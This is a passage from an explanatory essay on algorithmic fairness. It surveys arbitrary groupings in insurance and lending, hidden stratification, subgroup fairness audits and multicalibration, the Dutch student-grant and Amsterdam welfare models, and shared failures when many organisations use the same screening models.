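The insurer in that case, SNS Reaal, would not explain the difference. Another insurer, ASR, said that premiums vary in streets with different sorts of housing. A letter in a house number often marks a building split into flats, which may make the group easier to understand. The study doesn't show that machine learning found the pattern. An ordinary table of claims by address could have revealed it.

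In a survey of 999 Dutch people, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found that respondents considered house numbers the least logical basis for a premium. The less logical a practice seemed, the less fair people thought it was. The survey also asked about odd and even house numbers as a hypothetical example.

Insurers have used other unprotected groups too. According to DutchNews.nl's *Black cars can be more expensive to insure than green* (2016), the Consumentenbond found that Reaal charged €1,423 to insure a black Audi and €1,295 for a green one. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, later studied 18 insurers and 47.7 million policies. Its *Call to insurers* (2025) reports that almost half the insurers had higher profit margins on loyal customers in at least one product group. The AFM compared premiums with expected costs, so a difference in risk doesn't explain the gap.

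The evidence about browsers is weaker. Wachter writes that job applicants are more likely to succeed if they apply through Chrome than through browsers such as Internet Explorer or Safari. Her source leads back to a 2013 article in The Atlantic about Evolv, the company that stopped using commuting distance to predict how long workers would stay. Cornerstone later bought Evolv, according to Fortune (2015), and analysed data on about 50,000 people hired after taking its online test. Those who used a browser they had to install stayed about 15% longer and performed better, according to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015).

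The browser correlation was found among people who already had jobs. Michael Housman, Cornerstone's chief analytics officer, said that the company had found no evidence of a causal link and that its clients did not consider browsers when hiring. Employers did use Evolv's scores, and Xerox stopped looking at the résumés of applicants whom Evolv's test rated "red", according to MIT Technology Review (2013), but this doesn't show that the browser affected the rating.

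Wachter's source on typing habits leads back to a 2013 CNNMoney report. According to Newser's summary of that report, the lender Kreditech marked applicants down for writing entirely in capitals or using none, and another lender, Lenddo, checked whether applicants' Facebook friends had been late repaying Lenddo. Wachter writes that applicants with friends who defaulted are likely to be rejected, but the summary doesn't support that.

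ZestFinance also used capital letters to assess borrowers, but its claims about their link to risk are anecdotal, resting on remarks by its chief executive, Douglas Merrill, without published figures. In the Los Angeles Times' *Some lenders are judging you on much more than finances* (2015), he called people who type their names in capitals "a much higher risk". In the Los Angeles Business Journal, he called the risk only "slightly higher" and said the company did not know exactly why. He also told American Banker that all lower case was slightly better than all capitals, and correct case much better.

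The best evidence on typing comes from a German online furniture shop that delivers goods before customers pay. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed 270,399 of its purchases. They used ten facts that a website can easily collect, including the device, the time of day, whether the customer typed only in lower case, and whether they mistyped their email address. These facts predicted which customers would fail to pay with an AUC of 69.6%, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau's score. Combining the facts with the score raised the AUC to 73.6%, so each contained information that the other lacked.

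The shop combined these facts with credit scores to screen out customers with a predicted default rate above 10%. The example of the lender's tree is therefore close to a documented practice, though this doesn't show that the shop's model contained the same kind of nameless leaf. Berg and colleagues think that some of the features are proxies for income or character. For instance, the difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the difference between customers with a median credit score and those with a score at the 80th percentile, and owning an Apple device is a strong sign of a high income. A group that looks arbitrary may therefore be partly a group of poorer people.

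Berg and colleagues also expect customers to change their behaviour if they learn what lenders measure. Typing a capital letter is easy, so that clue could soon stop being useful. Buying a more expensive phone is harder, and people who can't afford one would stay in the same group.

### Hidden stratification

A model can also fail a group because one label covers several kinds of case. Radiologists might give every X-ray of a collapsed lung the same label, though some patients already have a tube to drain the air and others haven't been treated. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, of whom 800 have a tube, and the model finds the condition in 95% of those with a tube and 60% of those without.

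| | Patients | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Without a tube | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **880 (88%)** | **120** |

The model finds 88% of all cases but misses 40% of the patients who still need treatment. It may have learned to recognise the tube, which is easy to see and usually points to the right answer in the training data. Nobody recorded which patients had a tube, so the hospital can calculate only the overall rate, not separate rates for patients with and without one.

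Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In a public collection of chest X-rays, they marked which patients with a collapsed lung had a tube. A model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. They found such failures can also occur when a subtype is rare, hard to see or poorly labelled.

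Untreated patients are a group any doctor would understand, unlike the lender's leaf of 200. The model's errors on them went unnoticed because the records had no column for the chest tube. Comparing its errors by sex, age and race could easily have missed the problem, since all of those groups can include people with an untreated collapsed lung.

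## Finding disadvantaged groups that nobody specified

An audit that compares one attribute at a time can miss a disadvantaged group even when the records contain everything needed to define it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. With 250 applicants in each combination, the acceptances look like this:

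| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| **Acceptance rate** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

A model can reject every Black woman and every white man and still show no gap when its decisions are compared by race alone or by sex alone. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research in which common methods for making models fairer often closed the gaps for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

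With two yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check all four combinations. With 20, an auditor defining a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. A computer that checked a million groups a second would take about an hour. With 40 attributes, it would take about 385,000 years.

An auditor also has to decide what counts as a group. If any set of people counts, every model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a fairly simple rule, and search for the worst-treated one without listing them all.

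### Searching for the worst-treated group

Their measure of how unfairly a model treats a group is

share of all applicants who are in the group × gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate.

For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A model passes if no group's value exceeds a chosen limit. Weighting by size keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also lets a model pass while treating a small group very badly. The lender's decision tree refused all 200 people in one leaf and approved the other 9,800 applicants, so the leaf's value is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A group containing half of all applicants would have about the same value if its acceptance rate were only 4 percentage points below the overall rate.

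To search for such groups, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the applicants' attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, the second model can't do better than always guessing the more common decision. If it does better, its rule identifies a group that the first model treats differently. In the example, always guessing "accept" is right half the time, while guessing "reject" for Black women and "accept" for everyone else is right 75% of the time.

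Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the group is essentially as hard as learning such a rule. Unless some standard assumptions in computer science are wrong, no fast method is guaranteed to succeed on every dataset. Ordinary machine learning often works well in practice, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that every group is treated alike. The search also covers only the attributes the auditor lists. Kearns and colleagues use protected attributes, so their search would miss the lender's leaf unless the auditor added the time of day, the browser and the use of capitals.

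The same search can help train a fairer model. One program, the Learner, trains a model, and another, the Auditor, finds the group with the largest violation. The Learner then trains again with a penalty for that group's gap. Since closing one gap can open another, both programs take all earlier rounds into account. The final system picks at random among the models the Learner produced, so two people with identical files may get different decisions.

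Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities. The model used 122 features to predict which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the Auditor searched for groups using 18 features related to race. The researchers compared false positive rates instead of acceptance rates. The least restricted model was wrong about 12% of the time, with a worst violation of 0.025. A violation of that size could mean that a group of low-crime communities, making up 10% of the total, had a false positive rate that differed from the average by 25 percentage points. Removing the violation raised the error to about 21%, compared with 30% for a model that always predicts low crime. The researchers measured these results on the same data they used for training, so the results don't show how fair the models would be to other communities.

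### Multicalibration

Another approach is to require accurate scores for every group instead of equal treatment. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a model multicalibrated if, for every group in a chosen collection and every score v,

|average true risk of the group's members who score v − v| ≤ a small tolerance.

The definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group. The collection can include any group that isn't too small and that a simple enough rule can identify, even if the rule doesn't mention a protected attribute.

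Ordinary calibration checks only a few large groups. If half the members of a group are certain to repay and half are certain to default, a model that gives them all a 50% risk of default is calibrated for the group as a whole, but it overstates the risk of those who will repay. If a simple rule can identify these borrowers, multicalibration requires the model to score them correctly.

The training method corrects one group at a time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of default, and 200 of them default. The score matches the overall default rate, but it is too high for the 400 borrowers who work night shifts, of whom only 40 default.

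1. The program compares scores with outcomes in each group and finds that the night workers' scores are 10 points too high.
2. It lowers their scores to 10%.
3. It checks again. The other 600 borrowers still have a score of 20%, but 160 of them default, so it raises their scores to 27%.
4. It continues until no sufficiently large group has scores that are wrong by more than the tolerance.

A correction for one group can upset the scores of another that overlaps with it, so the program may have to return to a group several times. It can't go round in circles, because each correction lowers the total squared error by

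number of people corrected × (size of the correction)².

For the night workers, that is 400 × 0.1² = 4. If every score starts at 50%, the average squared error is 0.25. Suppose the program corrects only groups that make up at least 1% of borrowers and whose scores are wrong by at least 5 points. Each correction then lowers the average error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. Since the error can't fall below zero, the program must stop after at most 0.25 ÷ 0.000025 = 10,000 corrections. A real program can only estimate the gaps from samples, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case.

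Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all, because its corrections improve the predictions. Making error rates equal can reduce accuracy a lot, as it did for the communities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also doubt that unequal error rates are always unfair. They imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are accurate. The first city's mayor could still complain that its sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain while the other city's were given 20%, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

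This argument is weaker if better information would have picked out the sunny days, or the reliable borrowers. Multicalibration can use only the features that the lender has. Because it corrects wrong scores, it would also do nothing for the 200 people in the lender's leaf, whose score of 30% matches their default rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address unfair data, and that preferential treatment may be justified where, for instance, past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries.

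### Training for the worst-off share

An organisation may not have data on the attributes an auditor wants to search. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives several reasons: privacy laws restrict the collection of data on race, religion and sexuality, people often leave questions about them blank, and guesses based on other data are largely inaccurate.

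Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a way of training that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, or how many groups there are. The developer chooses only the smallest share of users to protect, such as 20%. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is the penalty for the model's errors. Their method sets a cutoff, ignores users whose loss is below it, and minimises

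the average of (loss − cutoff)² over all users, with zero for those below the cutoff.

If four users have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the cutoff is 2, they contribute 0, 0, 1 and 16. The worst-served user accounts for half of the total loss in ordinary training but 94% here. As the model improves for that user, others may become the worst off and get more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this procedure caps the average loss of every group at least as large as the chosen share, whoever is in it.

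The new method aims to stop a feedback loop in which badly served users leave, so the next model has even less data about people like them. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training was about equally accurate for both at first, but in most runs one group shrank by chance and rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. With the new method, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

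Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African American English and standard American English. Online workers used one of the systems to retype tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed 1,000 responses into a simulation of who would stay. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for standard English fell slightly. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers who typed in African American English didn't necessarily speak it.

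Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it treats as worst off may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination. In lending, some of the largest errors are for low-risk borrowers who defaulted after a sudden illness, which no model could have predicted. Mistakes in the records also produce large errors, so training may concentrate on bad data. A guarantee for every group that makes up at least 20% of borrowers doesn't cover the lender's leaf, which contains 2%.

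### Clustering audits and Dutch student grants

Clustering can identify the people a model served badly, which training for the worst-off share doesn't do. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit offers a free clustering tool for this. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The auditor first chooses a measure for each person, such as whether the model made an error about them or marked them as high risk.

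1. The tool starts with everyone in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which the measure varies most from person to person.
3. It splits that cluster in two according to people's features. Each person joins the half whose typical answers match more of their own.
4. It keeps the split if both halves are large enough, and repeats the process until it can't split any further.
5. It uses records held back from the clustering to test whether each cluster's average differs from everyone else's.

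The tool could help find hidden stratification if it used errors as its measure. For example, it could help find a diagnostic model's failures on untreated patients if the data contain features that separate those patients from the rest.

Holstege and colleagues tested the tool on a points system that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used without machine learning from 2012 to 2023. The system helped DUO choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant for living away from their parents. Each student got points for their age and their distance from their parents, and DUO multiplied these by a factor for the type of education. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 21-year-old living 2 to 5 kilometres from their parents had 65 points, which became 78 in the lowest levels of vocational education (a factor of 1.2) and 52 at university (a factor of 0.8).

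In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. It announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool could have pointed to this group without data on anyone's origin. On the records of 214,599 students from 2014, it produced three clusters:

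| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The researchers later estimated the last column from national statistics on each combination of education, age and distance. Data from 2019 gave a similar result, with two clusters in which 46% and 17% of students were high risk.

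This was an easy test because the tool clustered students by the same three characteristics that DUO's points system used. Anyone who had read the points table could have predicted that the tool would find high scores among vocational students living near their parents. The link with migration background came from the national statistics. Without them, the tool's result would only have given an auditor a reason to ask who these students were. The tool would be more useful for a model whose rules nobody can read.

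The researchers also couldn't determine whether DUO was wrong about some students more often than others, because the true outcome was known for only 3,179 students, all of whom DUO had investigated. This problem is known as selective labels. They instead compared how often students were marked as high risk. Large samples can make small differences in these rates statistically significant. In the test data, the middle cluster's high-risk rate was 2 percentage points below everyone else's, but chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million tries.

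### Unexpected associations in language models

Most bias tests for language models look for a stereotype that researchers already have in mind. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, instead had models write short stories and looked for any description that was more common for some identities than others. Each set of two-character stories had more than 29,000 stories, which took place in 87 settings such as schools and workplaces.

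Another language model listed each character's main traits, broke them into simple descriptions and removed any that were true by definition, such as "female" for a woman. A separate program merged descriptions with similar meanings. To measure how distinctive a description was, the researchers calculated

(stories about this identity that contain it − the lowest number for any other identity) ÷ all stories about this identity.

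They kept a description if this was above zero and a statistical test found, at the 5% level, that its frequency differed between identities.

The method found hundreds of associations for most identities. Some were familiar, such as women being nervous in stories about law, and others were less expected, such as Black characters being entrepreneurs. The stories were mostly cheerful, so the researchers also asked for stories with conflict and disappointment, which raised the number of associations for women from 277 to 524. In those stories, the model more often wrote that Asian characters struggled to communicate.

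These counts probably overstate the number of separate biases. Suppose a word appears in 30 of 100 stories about Black characters, 28 about white ones, 25 about Asian ones and 5 about Middle Eastern ones. The method would give the first three identities positive scores and record three associations, though the real pattern is that the word is rare in stories about Middle Eastern characters. The researchers also applied the 5% significance level to each description separately, which produces some false positives. The models they tested were small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and leading models may write differently.

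Pan and colleagues' method also starts from named identities, so it finds unexpected biases against known groups. To find an unknown group from a language model's answers, researchers would have to vary many facts about the people in the prompts and search for the combinations that lead to worse treatment.

### False alarms and unreadable groups

If no real differences exist, 1,000 tests at the 5% level will give about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a difference counts as significant only if it reaches the 0.005% level.

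The clustering tool selects clusters that stand out in the data it searches, so testing them on the same data would make chance differences look real. Holstege and colleagues therefore set aside 20% of the students' data for the tests and used the Bonferroni correction. In simulations with no real bias, this combination prevented false findings.

Strict corrections make bias against small groups hard to detect. Suppose a lender accepts or refuses each applicant by tossing a coin. The chance that it refuses all 20 members of a group is about one in a million. If each of the 3.5 billion combinations had 20 members, about 3,300 of them would have every member refused by luck. With a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, refusing all 20 members of a group would not count as evidence of bias. The correction affects large groups much less, because a gap has to be only about 3.4 times as large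 as in a single test to count as evidence. An auditor who wants to detect bias against small groups therefore has to shorten the list of attributes or collect more records.

A real group may still have no usable description. In the test on American communities, each group was defined by a weighted sum of 18 features. A developer can reduce a gap without understanding the rule, and the multicalibration program only has to calculate who is in the group. But people who want to complain need to know that they belong to it, and a regulator needs to know whom the model harmed. The auditor could replace the rule with a simpler description, but this would leave out some members and include some people who don't belong to the group.

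Multicalibration can also miss label bias because, like ordinary calibration, it relies on the recorded outcome. Comparing acceptance rates doesn't require the label. At the hospital that predicted cost, such a comparison might have shown that few Black patients got a place, but not whether they were ill enough to need one.

### Amsterdam's welfare trial

Even when an organisation knows which groups to check, correcting one bias can lead to another, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports has investigated similar systems in five European countries. According to its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security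 agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam tried to do better. It began the project in 2021 and took advice from academics and consultants, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. The city chose a kind of model whose workings people can inspect. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

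In early tests, the first version of Amsterdam's welfare model unfairly singled out migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. In response, the city reweighted the training data, making some records count for more and others for less. It then checked the new version for bias by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth, and tried it on real applications. In this pilot, the model unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women instead.

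An invented example shows how reweighting can have this effect. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 applications, 400 from foreign nationals and 600 from Dutch nationals. Investigators found a problem in 160 of the foreign nationals' applications and 120 of the Dutch nationals' applications. To make the two rates equal, the city multiplies the foreign cases by 0.7 if they had a problem and by 1.2 if they didn't, and the Dutch cases by 1.4 if they had a problem and by 0.9 if they didn't. Women account for 30 of the 160 foreign cases with a problem, 90 of the 120 Dutch cases with a problem, and half of the cases without a problem in each group.

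| | Problem rate before reweighting | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 40% | 28% |
| Dutch nationals | 20% | 28% |
| Men | 31% | 27% |
| Women | 25% | 29% |

Reweighting by nationality has reversed the difference between men and women, because it makes the Dutch problem cases count for more and most of those are women's. The city could reweight by nationality and sex together, but the same thing could then happen with age or any other attribute. A live pilot could also show a new bias because new applicants may differ from the people in the old records.

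According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam concluded that Smart Check was still not fair and effective, and abandoned it. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot in response to a public records request. It could detect the second bias because it compared results by sex and nationality. If the extra investigations had instead fallen on people with an unusual combination of the 15 pieces of information, those comparisons could have looked normal.

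## When the same people are rejected everywhere

An audit of one system can't show whether the people it rejects will get a chance elsewhere. That depends on which systems other organisations use, and on whether those systems make the same mistakes.

### Equally good models that reject different people

The lender's decision tree used a question about the time of day, although a question about adverts would have worked almost as well. A tree built on the other question could be just as accurate overall but lead the lender to refuse different people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term *model multiplicity* for cases where many equally good models make different predictions about individuals. A developer can produce such models by changing the random numbers used in training or by drawing a different sample of records.

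In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. Each model is right about 999 people, so the employer has no reason of its own to prefer either, but its choice decides whether Alice or Juan gets an interview.

Multiplicity matters most for people near the threshold. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, an applicant might score 19% with one model and 21% with another, while someone who scores 2% would be accepted with either. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement is greatest near such thresholds and disproportionately affects minority groups. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on the cases they were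 more likely to get right.

An organisation can measure how much its decisions depend on the choice of model. It decides how much extra error it would tolerate, trains several models within that limit and counts the people whose result changes from one model to another. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small number of models gives a good estimate, as long as they differ in both their training data and their settings.

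### What sharing a screener changes

Suppose ten employers each use a screening model that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if the models' errors are independent, but one in five if all ten employers use the same model.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the employers use different models, but a quarter of good applicants have unusual files that each model rejects 65% of the time. Each model rejects the other good applicants 5% of the time, so each employer still rejects 20% of good applicants on average.

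| Screeners | Good applicants each employer rejects | Good applicants all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten models that find the same files difficult | 20% | 1 in 300 |
| One shared model | 20% | 1 in 5 |

No employer could tell these situations apart from its own records, because its error rate is the same in all three.

### Creel and Hellman's argument

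Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in the repetition. Their argument has four steps:

1. An employer or lender that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not wrong that person merely by being arbitrary.
2. If many organisations use the same model, or models trained on the same data, an arbitrary rule can shut the same people out of a whole sector.
3. Shutting someone out of work or credit does serious harm, so it needs a justification.
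4. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even serve the organisation that uses it.

They use "arbitrary" to mean badly suited to the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is foolish, but applicants have no right to have the employer pursue its interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race wrongs them, but not because the rule is arbitrary in this sense, since a racist rule can be profitable. An applicant who trained to meet a job's advertised requirements may also have a complaint if the employer ignores them, but that complaint is about a broken promise.

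American law requires lenders to explain refusals. Creel and Hellman think this requirement serves to expose discrimination, show people what they could change, and let them correct errors, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened. On their view, it doesn't imply that borrowers have a right to sensible decisions.

The second step relies on models' tendency to learn accidental patterns in their data, as when a lender's model marked down everyone called Jamila. An applicant with that name loses one loan if a single lender makes this mistake, but she could be unable to borrow at all if every lender makes it, whether or not people called Jamila are a group that can be discriminated against.

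Creel and Hellman defend the third step only briefly, pointing out that theories based on freedom, on people's capabilities and on social equality all give reasons to object to such exclusion. They also think that very severe exclusion may be unjustified even when the rule behind it serves an employer's aims. Arbitrariness therefore matters less to the argument than it first seems to, because it just removes one possible excuse for the harm.

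### Do public bodies owe reasons?

The first step is harder to accept when the decision-maker is a public body. An employer can pursue its own aims, but a court or welfare office is supposed to act for the public, and people usually can't go to a competitor. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines multiplicity in tools that predict reoffending. If a judge detains a defendant because of one model's score, when an equally accurate model would have rated them low risk, a single arbitrary decision does serious harm.

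Creel and Hellman limit their claim to fields where nothing specifies the criteria for decisions, and they name criminal justice as an area where other rights make arbitrariness matter. They also reply more generally that if a decision-maker has a duty to serve the public, a decision that fails to do so is wrong because it breaches that duty, not because it is arbitrary.

This reply works for a welfare office that refuses money to someone legally entitled to it. It works less well for a decision like Amsterdam's about whose application to investigate. If two equally accurate models select different people, the city serves the public equally well with either, but someone under investigation could still object that the city had no reason to choose them over the people the other model would have selected.

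Creel and Hellman could answer that people often regard lotteries as fair. But a lottery gives everyone a new chance each time, while a fixed model keeps selecting people with the same features. Their first step is therefore most convincing for private organisations that are free to set their own criteria.

### Does sharing a model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the second step. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job however employers rank them. When employers share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. Rejection by one employer therefore doesn't mean rejection by all. The one-in-five figure would describe unemployment only if employers left jobs empty instead of lowering their standards.

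Sharing a model can change who misses out, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it makes a whole social group more likely to be excluded. If every available model ranked one group or another last, sharing any of them would guarantee that some group was shut out. If no model ranked a group last, sharing one would prevent that outcome, whereas a mixture of models could still leave a whole group jobless by chance.

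Their point about numbers is convincing for jobs, but less so for loans. A lender has no fixed number of loans to give out and may approve everyone below its risk threshold. If all lenders use the same model, a reliable borrower whom it wrongly rates as too risky gets no loan, although another model might have approved them.

The same people could also be rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good model would update its rankings as people gain qualifications and perform well at work. But someone nobody hires has no recent performance to show, just as someone refused credit can't build a credit history.

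### Measuring shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. If two models each fail 20% of people, chance alone would make both fail 4%. If the actual share is 12%, the ratio is 3.

In their experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples, though the two kinds of model had almost identical error rates. In the census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss much of the problem. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, models built on a shared pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from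 scratch.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets of text, images and speech. In one speech dataset, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. In every dataset, the systems failed together more often than chance would predict.

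Better models didn't help these cases much. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that the other two got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. In one instance, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared failures but created 78 new ones.

Models may share some failures because the cases are hard. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists judging pictures of skin lesions made the same mistakes more often than two models did. On pictures that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors were close to independent. But the models' shared failures also depended on skin colour. They were 8.2 percentage points more common than expected by chance for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less common for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour.

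### Language models make similar mistakes

Language models tend to make correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies.

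Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had shared one model, 75% would have received none. However, the firms were all filling the same job, and some applicants were probably unsuitable for it.

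In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between pairs of invented applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose them less than half the time. Tossing a coin for each model would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before they were trained to follow instructions and 17.3% afterward.

Much of this increase seems to reflect better judgment, because the trained models gave more weight to how well applicants' skills and experience matched the job. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

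### Evidence from real hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual job applications. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and were then scored by models trained on how employers' existing staff had played. The vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

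On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people applying to four positions would have been rejected by all of them, as would about 0.02% of people applying to ten. The actual rates were 10% and 4%. A more careful comparison, based on each position's own rejection rate, also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

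The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there was little difference in quality for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and some of the people pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for all the jobs they chose. The researchers could not check this because they had no measure of applicants' quality.

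To check whether those people would have done better elsewhere, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

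These results concern game scores from before employers widely used language models, and other vendors' systems may behave differently. An applicant may never learn that one company screened all their applications, which is partly why cases such as the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* are hard to bring.

### Adding randomness

Creel and Hellman recommend that employers choose at random among several good models for each decision. Suppose ten employers do this with the model that misses Alice and the one that misses Juan. Each employer still overlooks one of the ten qualified applicants, but the chance that all ten employers reject Alice falls from certainty to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The employers must choose separately, because if their shared vendor chose once for all of them, they would all use the same model.

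This doesn't reduce accuracy if the models are equally good, but it doesn't help a qualified person whom all of them reject. To reach them, employers would have to interview some rejected applicants at random, which costs more. Suppose 100 good and 900 unsuitable people apply to each of ten employers, and a shared model selects 80 of the good and 90 of the unsuitable for interviews. If each employer also interviews a random 10% of those the model rejects, the share of good applicants who get no interview anywhere falls from 20% to 7%. But each employer conducts 83 extra interviews to find two more good applicants.

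Randomness also makes decisions less consistent. Two people with identical applications can get different results, and an employer would have to tell the rejected one that the choice was random. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes this deliberate randomness, which can spread opportunities more widely, from arbitrariness that nobody controls.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes remedies for multiplicity that reduce disagreement between models, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. One organisation can use them to make its decisions more stable. But if every organisation converges on the same answers, people wrongly rejected by one will be rejected by all the others.

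### Using different models

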